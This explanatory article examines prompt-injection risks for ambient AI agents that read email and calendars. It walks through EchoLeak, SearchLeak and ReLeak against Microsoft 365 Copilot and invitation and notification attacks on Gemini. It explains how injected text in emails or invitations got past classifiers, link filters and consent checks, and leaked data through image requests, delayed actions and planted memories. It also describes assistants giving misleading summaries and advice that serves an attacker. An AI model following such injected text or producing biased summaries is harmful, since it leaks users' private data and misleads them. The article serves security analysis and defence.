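# The Security and Alignment Costs of Ambient Agents That Read Untrusted Content

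## What ambient agents do, and why reading exposes them

An ambient agent is an AI system that starts work in response to events, such as a message arriving or a timer ending, as well as when its user asks. Most run on a large language model, a program that continues the text it receives and can call tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, add a calendar entry or send a reply. In the usual example, email, an ambient assistant sorts and summarizes messages and drafts replies before its user opens the inbox. To do this, it has to read every message, including those from strangers, while it has access to the user's private data.

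Chase (2025) described ambient agents in *Introducing ambient agents*, written for LangChain, a company that makes software for building such systems. In Chase's description, they "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", sometimes handling several events at once. An event stream is a running feed of things that have happened, such as new mail or a changed appointment. A chatbot, by contrast, waits for a person to type each message. Chase objected that starting each task this way takes effort and that a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Ambient agents need no opening message, and many check for new events on a schedule.

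Chase wanted ambient agents to involve the user rather than act with full autonomy. The agent may notify the user of something it has no power to act on, such as a contract waiting for a signature. It may ask a question when it lacks a fact, such as whether the user wants to attend a conference. Or it may submit an action for review, so that an outgoing email stays a draft until the user approves or edits it. Chase argued that human involvement lowers the stakes, because no errant email can be sent without a person's decision. That argument applies to the agent's actions but not to its reading, which is finished before the user hears anything.

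Academic work often calls such systems "proactive". In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone and a simulated user to test them. In their example, an assistant sees a half-finished shopping list and a text from a roommate about soap, and adds soap to the list unasked. While their own assistant is observing, it can only read, wait or send the user a proposal. Once the user accepts a proposal, the assistant can use every function of every app. As on real phones, when an email arrives, the user sees a notification with the sender, the subject line and the first few words, while the assistant receives the whole message.

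### A morning's mail

A user might give an email assistant one standing instruction, to sort the overnight mail and prepare replies by eight each morning. A standing instruction is a rule that the assistant applies to later events without a new request. If forty messages arrive overnight, the assistant labels each one as urgent, needing a reply or able to wait, and writes a half-page summary of the batch. It then drafts replies and calendar entries, which the user can accept, edit or discard. In Chase's terms, the summary is a notification and each drafted reply is a request for review.

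To get background for its replies, the assistant also searches older mail, the calendar, the address book and perhaps a memory file of the user's habits. The forty messages come from colleagues, a bank, an airline, several mailing lists and a few strangers. All of them are untrusted content, meaning text or images that neither the user nor the assistant's operator wrote or approved. This includes the colleagues' messages, because a colleague may forward something without reading it to the end or may have lost control of an account.

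### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The developer's instructions, the user's standing instruction and the forty messages all go into that sequence, and the model computes which token is likely to come next. Nothing in this process reliably separates commands from material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate adds hidden text addressed to the model, and the CV then works as an instruction when it should have been data.

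Databases had a problem that looks much the same. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and carelessly written programs pasted a visitor's input straight into a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a web form could then read or alter the entire database. Parameterized queries solved this. The program sends a command with a gap for the visitor's input, and the database determines the command's structure before the gap is filled, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

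That remedy needs a grammar that lets a machine tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

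Researchers can measure how much a model confuses instructions with the text it is asked to process. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into the model's architecture, describes a standard test with 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and a text. Testers add an unrelated command, called the probe, to either the instruction or the text and compare the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out probes in the instruction and ignores probes in the text. Narisetty and colleagues, citing work of this kind, report that current models maintain no usable separation and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces one.

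Developers try to set foreign text apart by wrapping it in markers, labeling it as tool output, and warning the model about it. These measures help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they "do not create a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers the explanation that a model can mistake low-ranking text, such as a web page, for text from a higher-ranking role, such as the user, and finds that the degree of this confusion predicts whether an attack will succeed. It also cites two 2025 studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks (attacks designed with knowledge of the defense) succeeded almost every time against models with nearly perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

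The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he coined the term "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. He named it after SQL injection. Many people now use the term to mean a user tricking a chatbot into saying what it should not. The kind that matters for ambient agents is *indirect* prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper showed that an attacker with no access to the system could control it remotely, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built by the researchers.

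The early 2023 paper described several ways of delivering the hidden text. For example, an attacker can plant it on a public page and wait for somebody's search to retrieve it, or email it to anyone whose mail passes through an automated spam filter, a personal assistant or an AI-equipped mail program. The paper gave email only one sentence, but it is the ordinary way for hidden text to reach the morning-mail assistant.

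### What changes when reading is passive

Strangers can choose what an ambient agent reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that in a plain chatbot, an attacker can reach only what the user types. An assistant that searches the web is more exposed, but the user still picks the question, and the attacker has to hope that the search returns the planted page. When an assistant reads an inbox, anyone who knows the address can send it text whenever they like, as often as the spam filter allows.

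Repeated attempts matter because a model resists each injection only with some probability. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, so some of the model's resistance held up under repeated attempts. Even so, a defender who tests an agent with one message and then lets it read mail for a year will underestimate the risk.

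A person who asks a chatbot about one web page has that page in mind and may notice a strange answer, but the owner of the morning-mail assistant is asleep while it reads and wakes to a summary. Even a vigilant owner may see nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a person looking at a page still affected the model that read it.

The messages also share one context, meaning all the text a model has before it at a given moment. The assistant needs the whole batch to summarize it, and it needs older mail and the calendar to answer a message. A stranger's text therefore appears alongside text from the user's bank and lawyer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections found on the web, attributes the vulnerability to combining developers' instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context. An attack in one message can also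 affect how the assistant handles others. Greshake and colleagues foresaw that an injected model could give a false summary of emails from *other* senders. Running the model separately on each message would keep an attack from affecting other messages' labels, but summarizing the whole batch still requires combining material from the separate messages.

Finally, an ambient agent has no fresh request to check its actions against. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a common safeguard, a monitor that compares each planned action with the user's original intent. If a user asks how many appointments fall on Thursday and the agent tries to send an email, the mismatch is obvious. The morning-mail assistant, however, works from an instruction to get the answers ready. Under that instruction, a helpful assistant might reply, accept an invitation, attach a document or forward a thread, and an attacker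 can ask for any of these actions.

Agents do not obey everything they read. Narisetty and colleagues ran injection attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. With no defense in place, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time in the Slack messaging tasks, 19.0% in the banking tasks and never in the workspace tasks, which cover email and calendars. The researchers checked that the zero was real. In a representative case, the user asked for the day's appointments, the model read the hidden instruction in a calendar entry, and it answered the question and did nothing else. The researchers explain that the Slack and banking tasks already had the agent posting messages and moving money, so it could carry out an injected action along with the requested ones, whereas when asked to read and summarize, it only answered.

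The researchers tested a weak model on only eight user tasks per application, and they expect a stronger model to give attackers more to exploit. Still, if their explanation is right, the morning-mail assistant is safest when it labels and summarizes and most exposed when it starts to prefill.

### The confused deputy and its relatives

Computer security had a term for this situation long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its own system directory to store usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing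 records.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" because it held authority from both the user and the system and could not keep the two apart. A program in that position is a deputy, and it becomes a confused deputy when an outsider steers it into misusing its authority. The morning-mail assistant holds its user's authority and reads text from forty senders. David C argues that the old version of the problem could be fixed, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only limit the damage the confusion causes.

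Hardy's compiler never had to say which of its permissions it was using. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, that is, authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy. The shared word "ambient" is a coincidence, but the combination is common enough: an assistant that logs in once and can then use the whole mailbox holds ambient authority over it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and grants rights to it. (CaMeL, a 2025 defense for AI agents, borrows the word for a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it.)

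Least privilege means that every program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, chiefly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. It is hard to apply to ambient agents because, unlike a program that prints invoices, an ambient agent has tasks that depend on messages that have not yet arrived. It is therefore convenient to grant the agent every permission in advance.

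Biba's 1977 integrity model assigns each program and each piece of data a level of trustworthiness. In the variant most useful for agents, a program *s* at level *L(s)* that reads data *o* at level *L(o)* drops to the lower of the two levels, min(*L(s)*, *L(o)*), and can then change only things at or below its new level. For example, if the user's calendar is at level 2 and a stranger's email is at level 0, an assistant that starts at level 2 drops to 0 when it reads the email and can no longer write to the calendar.

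A simpler version, which David C passes on from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Under Biba's rule, the assistant's level never rises again without a restart, so one message from a stranger would restrict what it can do until then. Narisetty and colleagues let the level rise again only after an endorsement through a trusted channel, which in practice often means asking the user. The main alternative is to split the agent so that the part that reads strangers' mail cannot act.

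### The lethal trifecta

Willison warned that an agent open to data theft combines three things that should never be combined: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then send the agent an instruction that makes it collect private data and send it to the attacker. Security specialists call this last step exfiltration. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instruction, or cannot send the data out.

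The morning-mail assistant always has the first two ingredients, because an inbox holds private data and accepts messages from anyone. Its security then depends on whether an attacker can get data out. Holding replies for review blocks the most obvious route, but Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can also send data out, including one that loads an image, and that a link can carry stolen data when the user clicks on it. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the particular route that researchers found, which protects that one product but does little for a user who connects a mail tool from one company to a browsing tool from another.

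Willison has little faith in filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because that rate is unacceptable in web security. The trifecta, however, covers only data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out could still delete a message, accept a false appointment or mislead its owner.

### Security costs, alignment costs and lost utility

A security cost arises when the agent does something its user never authorized, such as leaking a file, sending a message or changing a record. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a single incoming email leak company data. Such costs are comparatively easy to define because each involves a specific action and a permission that somebody abused.

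An alignment cost is the degree to which an agent's advice, memory or priorities come to serve someone other than its user, even if it takes no forbidden action. Greshake and colleagues described the model as a layer between people and their information that is easy to manipulate and likely to be trusted more than it deserves. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how a provider that controls only its own content, and sees none of the user's private data, can turn an agent's honest efforts at personalization toward the provider's goal. For example, an airline's email might lead the assistant to put that airline's offer at the top of its summary of the morning's mail and say that a cheaper rival's offer can wait. The assistant would have taken only actions the user asked for. Narisetty and colleagues note that checking actions does not protect against a misleading summary, and that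 CaMeL's designers put such harms outside its scope.

Lost utility means that a defended agent completes fewer tasks, runs more slowly or expensively, or asks for approval more often. When Narisetty and colleagues added Progent, a defense that checks every tool call against a set of rules, average attack success in their AgentDojo tests fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. The share of legitimate tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about fifteen times as many model calls.

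The three costs conflict most sharply in the chores that make an ambient assistant worth having. Narisetty and colleagues use the example of an agent told to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. This task requires a stranger's text to cause an action, so a design that forbids this cannot offer the feature. If the agent asks the user to approve each action, the attacker can try to deceive the user, who also grows tired of approving things. Narisetty and colleagues regard the question of which tasks of this kind can be secured as the deepest open problem in the field.

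## Microsoft 365 Copilot: one email that could leak company data

In January 2025, researchers at the AI security company Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential company data. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before they published their findings in June. Microsoft scored the severity of the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

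Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public material, mainly the report by Aim's research team, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). They ran no experiments, and because Microsoft keeps Copilot's filters secret, some of their conclusions are inferences. They call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that took data out of an AI system in commercial use, though the theft was a demonstration by researchers.

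### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It can search anything the user has permission to read. The attacker in the case study has no account at the company and cannot ask Copilot questions, but can send an employee an email.

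Microsoft screened outside text with a classifier, a program trained to recognize prompt injections and keep them from reaching the model. The classifier let the researchers' email through. Ravia explains that injections can be on any topic and in any tone or language, and that developers have few realistic examples to train a classifier on.

The email then sat unopened in the mailbox, where Copilot could search it. When the employee asked about a related subject, Copilot pulled the email into the same context as the company's internal files, with no safeguard to keep the two apart. Copilot's permission checks worked as intended, but they only confirmed that the employee could read each item, and employees may read their own mail. Reddy and Gujral count this step as a breach of least privilege.

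Once in the context, the email's instructions led the model to pick out sensitive details and write them into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have alerted the employee, but the model left the email out. A filter meant to remove links to outside sites missed some link formats. At this point the employee would still have had to click the link for any data to leave.

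The researchers removed the need for a click by having the answer include an image. A browser loads an image automatically by sending a request to its address, and this address contained the stolen text. The last safeguard, the content security policy, limits the sites from which a page may load images. Microsoft's list included one of its own services that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

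Anything in the model's context could have leaked this way, including the conversation so far, the files Copilot had retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the employee and the company. Other files the employee could open were safe unless Copilot had retrieved them.

### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what the email did. It means instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this to an example from older software, which is a case of Hardy's confused deputy.

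Ravia wanted a narrower term than "prompt injection" because narrow terms have helped defenders before. Programmers already used "buffer overflow" for any error in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. Ravia argued that naming one variety, the stack overflow, was important in developing a defense that stops most attacks of that kind. Willison (2025) saw no new pattern in EchoLeak and no need for a new term. Willison considered it an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products, and another instance of the lethal trifecta. Willison attributed it to a familiar problem, that a model cannot take into account where its tokens came from.

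Willison is right about the cause, but the term does describe something a system could check. A system that tracks where each text came from could stop external text from affecting what happens to internal text, however harmless the email looks, whereas a classifier has to infer from the email's text whether it is hostile. Reddy and Gujral suggest a simple version, in which Copilot answers from internal sources unless the user explicitly asks it to include external ones. They write that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

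They accept that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. An email assistant would lose more than that, because to draft a useful reply to a customer, it has to read the customer's message together with the user's calendar or price list. (Ravia also had a commercial reason to promote the term, since Aim was offering a product to block scope violations.)

### Whether the user still had to ask

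Press accounts differ on what triggered the attack. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) drew on an interview with Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, and wrote that Copilot scanned email in the background and followed the instructions it found. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes EchoLeak as working through documents that Copilot processed automatically.

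The more direct evidence shows that the employee still had to ask Copilot something. In Ravia's account, Copilot retrieves the email in response to a user's question, and Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The question could be innocent and unrelated to email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of an employee who asks about leave of absence. EchoLeak was zero-click in the sense that the victim did not have to open, click or approve anything.

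The attack therefore depended on what the employee asked Copilot. Ravia's team made its test email likely to match many everyday questions, but an attacker could not know when the employee would ask one or whether Copilot would retrieve that email over others.

The morning-mail assistant reads every message unprompted, so an attacker would not have to guess what its user might ask, and could choose which night it read the email. The data at risk would also change. In EchoLeak, the employee's question determined which private files Copilot read alongside the hostile email, so a question about a planned acquisition might have exposed the acquisition papers. For an overnight summary, the assistant would read the email alongside the rest of the night's mail and anything it had looked up to prepare replies.

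In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser displayed Copilot's answer, so the same attack on a morning summary would still succeed only when the user opened it. This offers little protection, because the user has the assistant in order to read its summaries.

A summary can also do harm without leaking anything. Permiso, a security company, found that text added to an email could make Copilot's summary include a convincing but false security alert. Users tend to believe such an alert because it seems to come from the system. According to TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot analyzes the whole message, including any text from an attacker, and the three Copilot interfaces the researchers tested did not all behave the same way. Someone had requested the summary in these tests, but an ambient assistant would show the false alert without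 being asked.

### Sending data without a send button

Copilot could not send email on its own. In Outlook it can write a draft, but the user has to approve and send it, as Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. Chase recommended the same arrangement for ambient agents, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent no email. The browser sent the data out in its request for an image, before the employee had anything to approve.

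Any program that displays a model's output with working links or images therefore gives the model a way to send data. This applies to draft replies too. If the mail program loads images in drafts, a draft could leak data while the user is still deciding whether to send it.

Microsoft lists other routes. An agent that can write to a public website can publish the data there. Even an agent whose tools carry no text can leak a single bit by calling a tool or not calling it, if the attacker can observe the effect. To judge whether an assistant can communicate with the outside, a designer has to examine its tools and every program that displays or acts on its output.

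Closing these routes is easier than fixing the model. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A classifier is probabilistic, while a browser that refuses to load any image from a model's answer is deterministic, because the refusal does not depend on what the model wrote. The user loses some conveniences, such as pictures and previews in answers.

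Reddy and Gujral rated eight countermeasures against each step of EchoLeak. They expect that strict limits on what the browser may load would stop the final leak, as would requiring a person to approve any use of external content. They do not expect labels on untrusted text to stop it. These ratings are theoretical. The content security policy that failed in EchoLeak also limited what the browser could load, but a permitted site would forward requests to sites that were not permitted.

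### The repair, and two later disclosures

Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. Gruss, who considered that a very long time for such a flaw, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. The process was slow partly because Aim had to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft now lets organizations restrict Copilot's use of external messages, and that Copilot strips some links and images from incoming content.

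Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, and its disclosure recorded no exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. But Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that most organizations had been at risk under Copilot's default settings. Ravia's team knew of no setting that a company's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

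In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that when somebody reports a flaw, it also looks for variants and protects against the whole class of flaws. For example, it said it had responded to an earlier leak through images by blocking that route and some untrusted links. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak through an image.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a separate flaw, CVE-2026-42824, in Copilot's search tool for companies. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which opened the search tool with a query already filled in, and Copilot followed the query as instructions. Microsoft had a check that made images in an answer harmless, but it ran only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The content security policy permitted requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing passed the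 data on.

In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived where the user's own request belongs. The attack therefore needed no hostile email in the mailbox, and a defense that distrusts only retrieved content would have missed it. EchoLeak could take only what was already in the context, but a SearchLeak attacker could have Copilot search the victim's mailbox for something specific, such as a login code that was still valid.

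Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak as critical but scores it at 6.5, and records a complete fix and no exploitation. The score is lower than EchoLeak's 9.3 mainly because Microsoft judged that EchoLeak also affected systems beyond the flawed component and allowed some tampering with data. The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's low score to the click it requires, but under the standard scoring formula a required click lowers a score by only about one point. Microsoft rated the possible loss of confidential data in the highest category for both flaws.

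Aim's research team now belongs to the network security company Cato Networks. On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more of the team's zero-click attacks on Copilot, each beginning with an email. As with EchoLeak, the user doesn't have to open the email, and the attack runs when they ask Copilot for something, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The data then leaves through an image, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs in an environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route again ran through Bing. Microsoft patched the three attacks between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers know of no victims. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes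 them as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

The record supports that verdict for the output. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks, the browser loaded an image from a Microsoft service, which forwarded the data. Microsoft has also done some work on the input side. In a July 2026 advisory on another Copilot flaw, Microsoft (2026) urged customers to turn on Outlook's tagging of external senders, which identifies untrusted content for Microsoft's defenses. That protection depends on each customer's settings, whereas the EchoLeak fix reached every customer automatically.

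## Google Gemini: calendar invitations that trigger actions later

The attacks on Copilot stole data. An attacker who takes over Google's assistant, Gemini, can also change a calendar, open apps on a phone and control devices in the home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They used the same products as the public but attacked only their own accounts. In most of their tests, they hid the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation.

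The attacker in the study knows the victim's email address and has an ordinary laptop and no training in machine learning. They can send an email or an invitation, or share a document. A Google Calendar setting determines whether invitations are added from everyone, from known senders only, or only once the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people never change this setting. A stricter setting might not stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom the researchers had in mind for some of the attacks, such as finding out where the victim is.

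### From an invitation to an open window

The invitation does nothing until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings they have this week. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the answer and passes tasks to separate agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and so on. The calendar agent returns the week's events, including the attacker's title, to the orchestrator. The user may never see that title. According to *Attacks on Gemini*, the security company Kaspersky's summary of this study and a later one, Gemini displayed only the first five events and left the rest behind a button, but it read them all.

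Google had separated the agents by letting only the orchestrator start them and by keeping each agent's working context private. But agents return their results to the orchestrator, and the calendar agent's results contained the attacker's instructions. The calendar agent could not control the user's windows, but the orchestrator could call the smart-home agent, which could. On Android phones, the orchestrator could also call an agent that opens other apps. In one test, Gemini started Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. Gemini was a confused deputy with authority over many apps, so an attacker could misuse any of them through text in a calendar invitation.

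### Why the attack waits

Google had also stopped hidden instructions from activating an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers got around this by writing the invitation so that Gemini would wait until the user sent another, ordinary message. Gemini answered the user's question about meetings, the user thanked it, and Gemini opened the windows. The thanks had nothing to do with windows, but it would have satisfied a check that only tested whether the user had just sent a message.

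Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already described this technique, called delayed tool invocation. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports a test in which Gemini summarized a document and then, when the user replied, saved the document's false claims about the user to its long-term memory. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive action once untrusted data has entered a conversation. Under Biba's integrity model, reading a stranger's invitation should also have lowered the conversation's level of trust, but in Gemini any message from the user was enough to raise it again.

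### The fourteen scenarios and their ratings

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios, first without defenses and then with a set of defenses they proposed.

| Risk without defenses | Scenarios | Risk with proposed defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing | Medium |
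| High | Abusive messages; turning on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation through saved memory | Very low |

Ten of the 14 rate as high or worse, which is 71%, though the paper puts the share at 73%.

The researchers adapted their method from a car security standard. They rate a threat's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Opening a window, for example, costs nothing and is easy to reverse, but it rates as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. By the paper's criteria, most of the attacks score 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, required knowledge and user interaction. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as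 "very likely".

None of the six scores measures how often an attack succeeds, so "very likely" means easy to attempt. Some of the demonstrations were milder than their labels suggest. The email theft demonstration extracted the subject line of one message, and the meeting theft demonstration extracted the titles of six events. The researchers did not build the worm, and for disinformation through saved memory they relied on Rehberger's test.

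Producing the false answers required no access to another app. In one test, the assistant read out abuse and a made-up medical diagnosis when the user asked about meetings. In another, it recommended investing in a project chosen by the attacker and gave the user a link to it. The researchers rated this as spam with a minor effect on the user, but it is also an alignment problem because the advice served the attacker.

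### Google's defenses

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, lists five measures. Classifiers screen for hostile instructions, and added text instructs the model to ignore any that get through. Gemini removes suspicious links and doesn't load outside images, which blocks the route EchoLeak used. It may ask for confirmation before a risky action such as deleting a calendar event, and it notifies users when it has stopped an attack. Nassi and colleagues write that these measures were missing or ineffective when they ran their tests.

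In its statement in the paper, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on working products. Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that its new defenses withstood them.

Nassi and colleagues proposed defenses that included isolating the agents from one another and requiring confirmation for actions that involve outside data. They estimated, but did not test, that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialized processors and months of preparation. Google's defenses partly overlapped with these proposals, and by August 2025 one of the three researchers had defeated Google's defenses with text messages.

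### Instructions by text message

That researcher was Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, which published the work the following June. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant, which can read a phone's notifications aloud. The hostile text could come by SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or any other app that displays messages as notifications. An attacker could make Gemini announce a fake message as if it came from one of the user's real contacts. The attacker didn't need to know any contact's name, because Gemini could take one from the other notifications. People tend to use this feature when they can't look at the phone, for example while driving, so they are unlikely to check the message.

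Yair first tried to control other apps with the old delay technique, but Gemini refused every time. Through trial and error, Yair found that Google now seemed to compare the user's reply with Gemini's last message, so a "yes" could open a window only if that message was a question about opening it.

Yair got past this check by having Gemini ask two questions at once, a harmless one and a hidden one in a form that the user could not hear or understand. When the user said yes to the harmless question, the check counted it as consent to the hidden one, because it relied on the written record of the conversation, which differed from what the user had heard. SafeBreach calls this "fake context alignment".

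Links had a similar weakness. Google had started checking whether a site was safe before Gemini opened it, but as with Copilot, a permitted address could forward the request elsewhere. In Yair's test, such an address led Gemini to join a Zoom call and stream video, though Yair had set up the phone so that a local server stood in for the permitted site.

The attacks also had two lasting effects that those in the calendar study did not. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, and it created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Saved memory is tied to the user's account, so a message to a phone could affect what Gemini does on a laptop or a smart speaker. A false name does little harm, but Kaspersky gives the more harmful example of a saved instruction to recommend a particular company whenever the user asks about investments.

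The daily task, a standing instruction written by the attacker, matters more for ambient agents. The attacker would no longer have to wait for the user to ask about messages, because Gemini would read new ones every evening, including any the attacker sent.

SafeBreach reported the flaws on August 17, 2025, and on November 14 Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the fix on its own servers and that the researchers found no sign of real attacks. The classifier screens incoming text, so a message it misses may still get past the consent check. Kaspersky advises users to hide message previews or stop Gemini from reading notifications. Either would work better than a filter, but the user would lose the feature.

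Google does not regard indirect prompt injection as a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It collects new attacks, generates variations of them and retrains its defenses on the results. It also keeps a central set of rules on confirmations, links and chaining tools, which it can change faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish reports that fewer attacks now succeed but gives no rate.

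### What the user still had to do

In both studies, the victim had to ask Gemini about their meetings, emails or messages. For the delayed actions, they also had to send a second message, such as "thanks" or "yes". Phishing also required the victim to follow a link and enter their details. Nassi and colleagues call their attacks "1/2-click" because people check their calendars and email several times a day anyway.

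In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a later attack, in which an invitation could make Gemini reveal private meetings when the user merely asked about their schedule. In a test described by Android Authority, the user asked whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini summarized the user's meetings for a particular day, put the summary in a new calendar event that the attacker could see, and told the user that the time was free. *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the attack got past Google's defenses, and Google has since fixed the flaw. The attacker received the data through the calendar itself, not through a link or an image. Creating an event looks harmless, unlike deleting one, which Google had given as its example of an action that needs confirmation.

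An always-on assistant can read a calendar without waiting for the user to ask. In May 2026, Google announced Daily Brief, which reads a subscriber's Gmail and calendar in the background and prepares a morning summary with suggested next steps. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) also introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs recurring tasks or responds to triggers while the user's phone is locked. The attacks described here predate both products, and the researchers tested neither. But if the flaw Miggo found were still open in an assistant of this kind, the attacker would no longer need the user to do anything.

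The role of the user's second message is harder to predict. A background task has no recent message from the user, so Google's check would have nothing to compare an action with. If the system counts the standing instruction as consent, the attacker has no reason to wait for a reply. If it requires fresh consent, an injected action could stay pending until the user responds to the morning summary. Daily Brief lets users chat about any item in it, and a message in that chat could trigger the delayed action. The feature also requires saved memory to be on, according to a Google help page.

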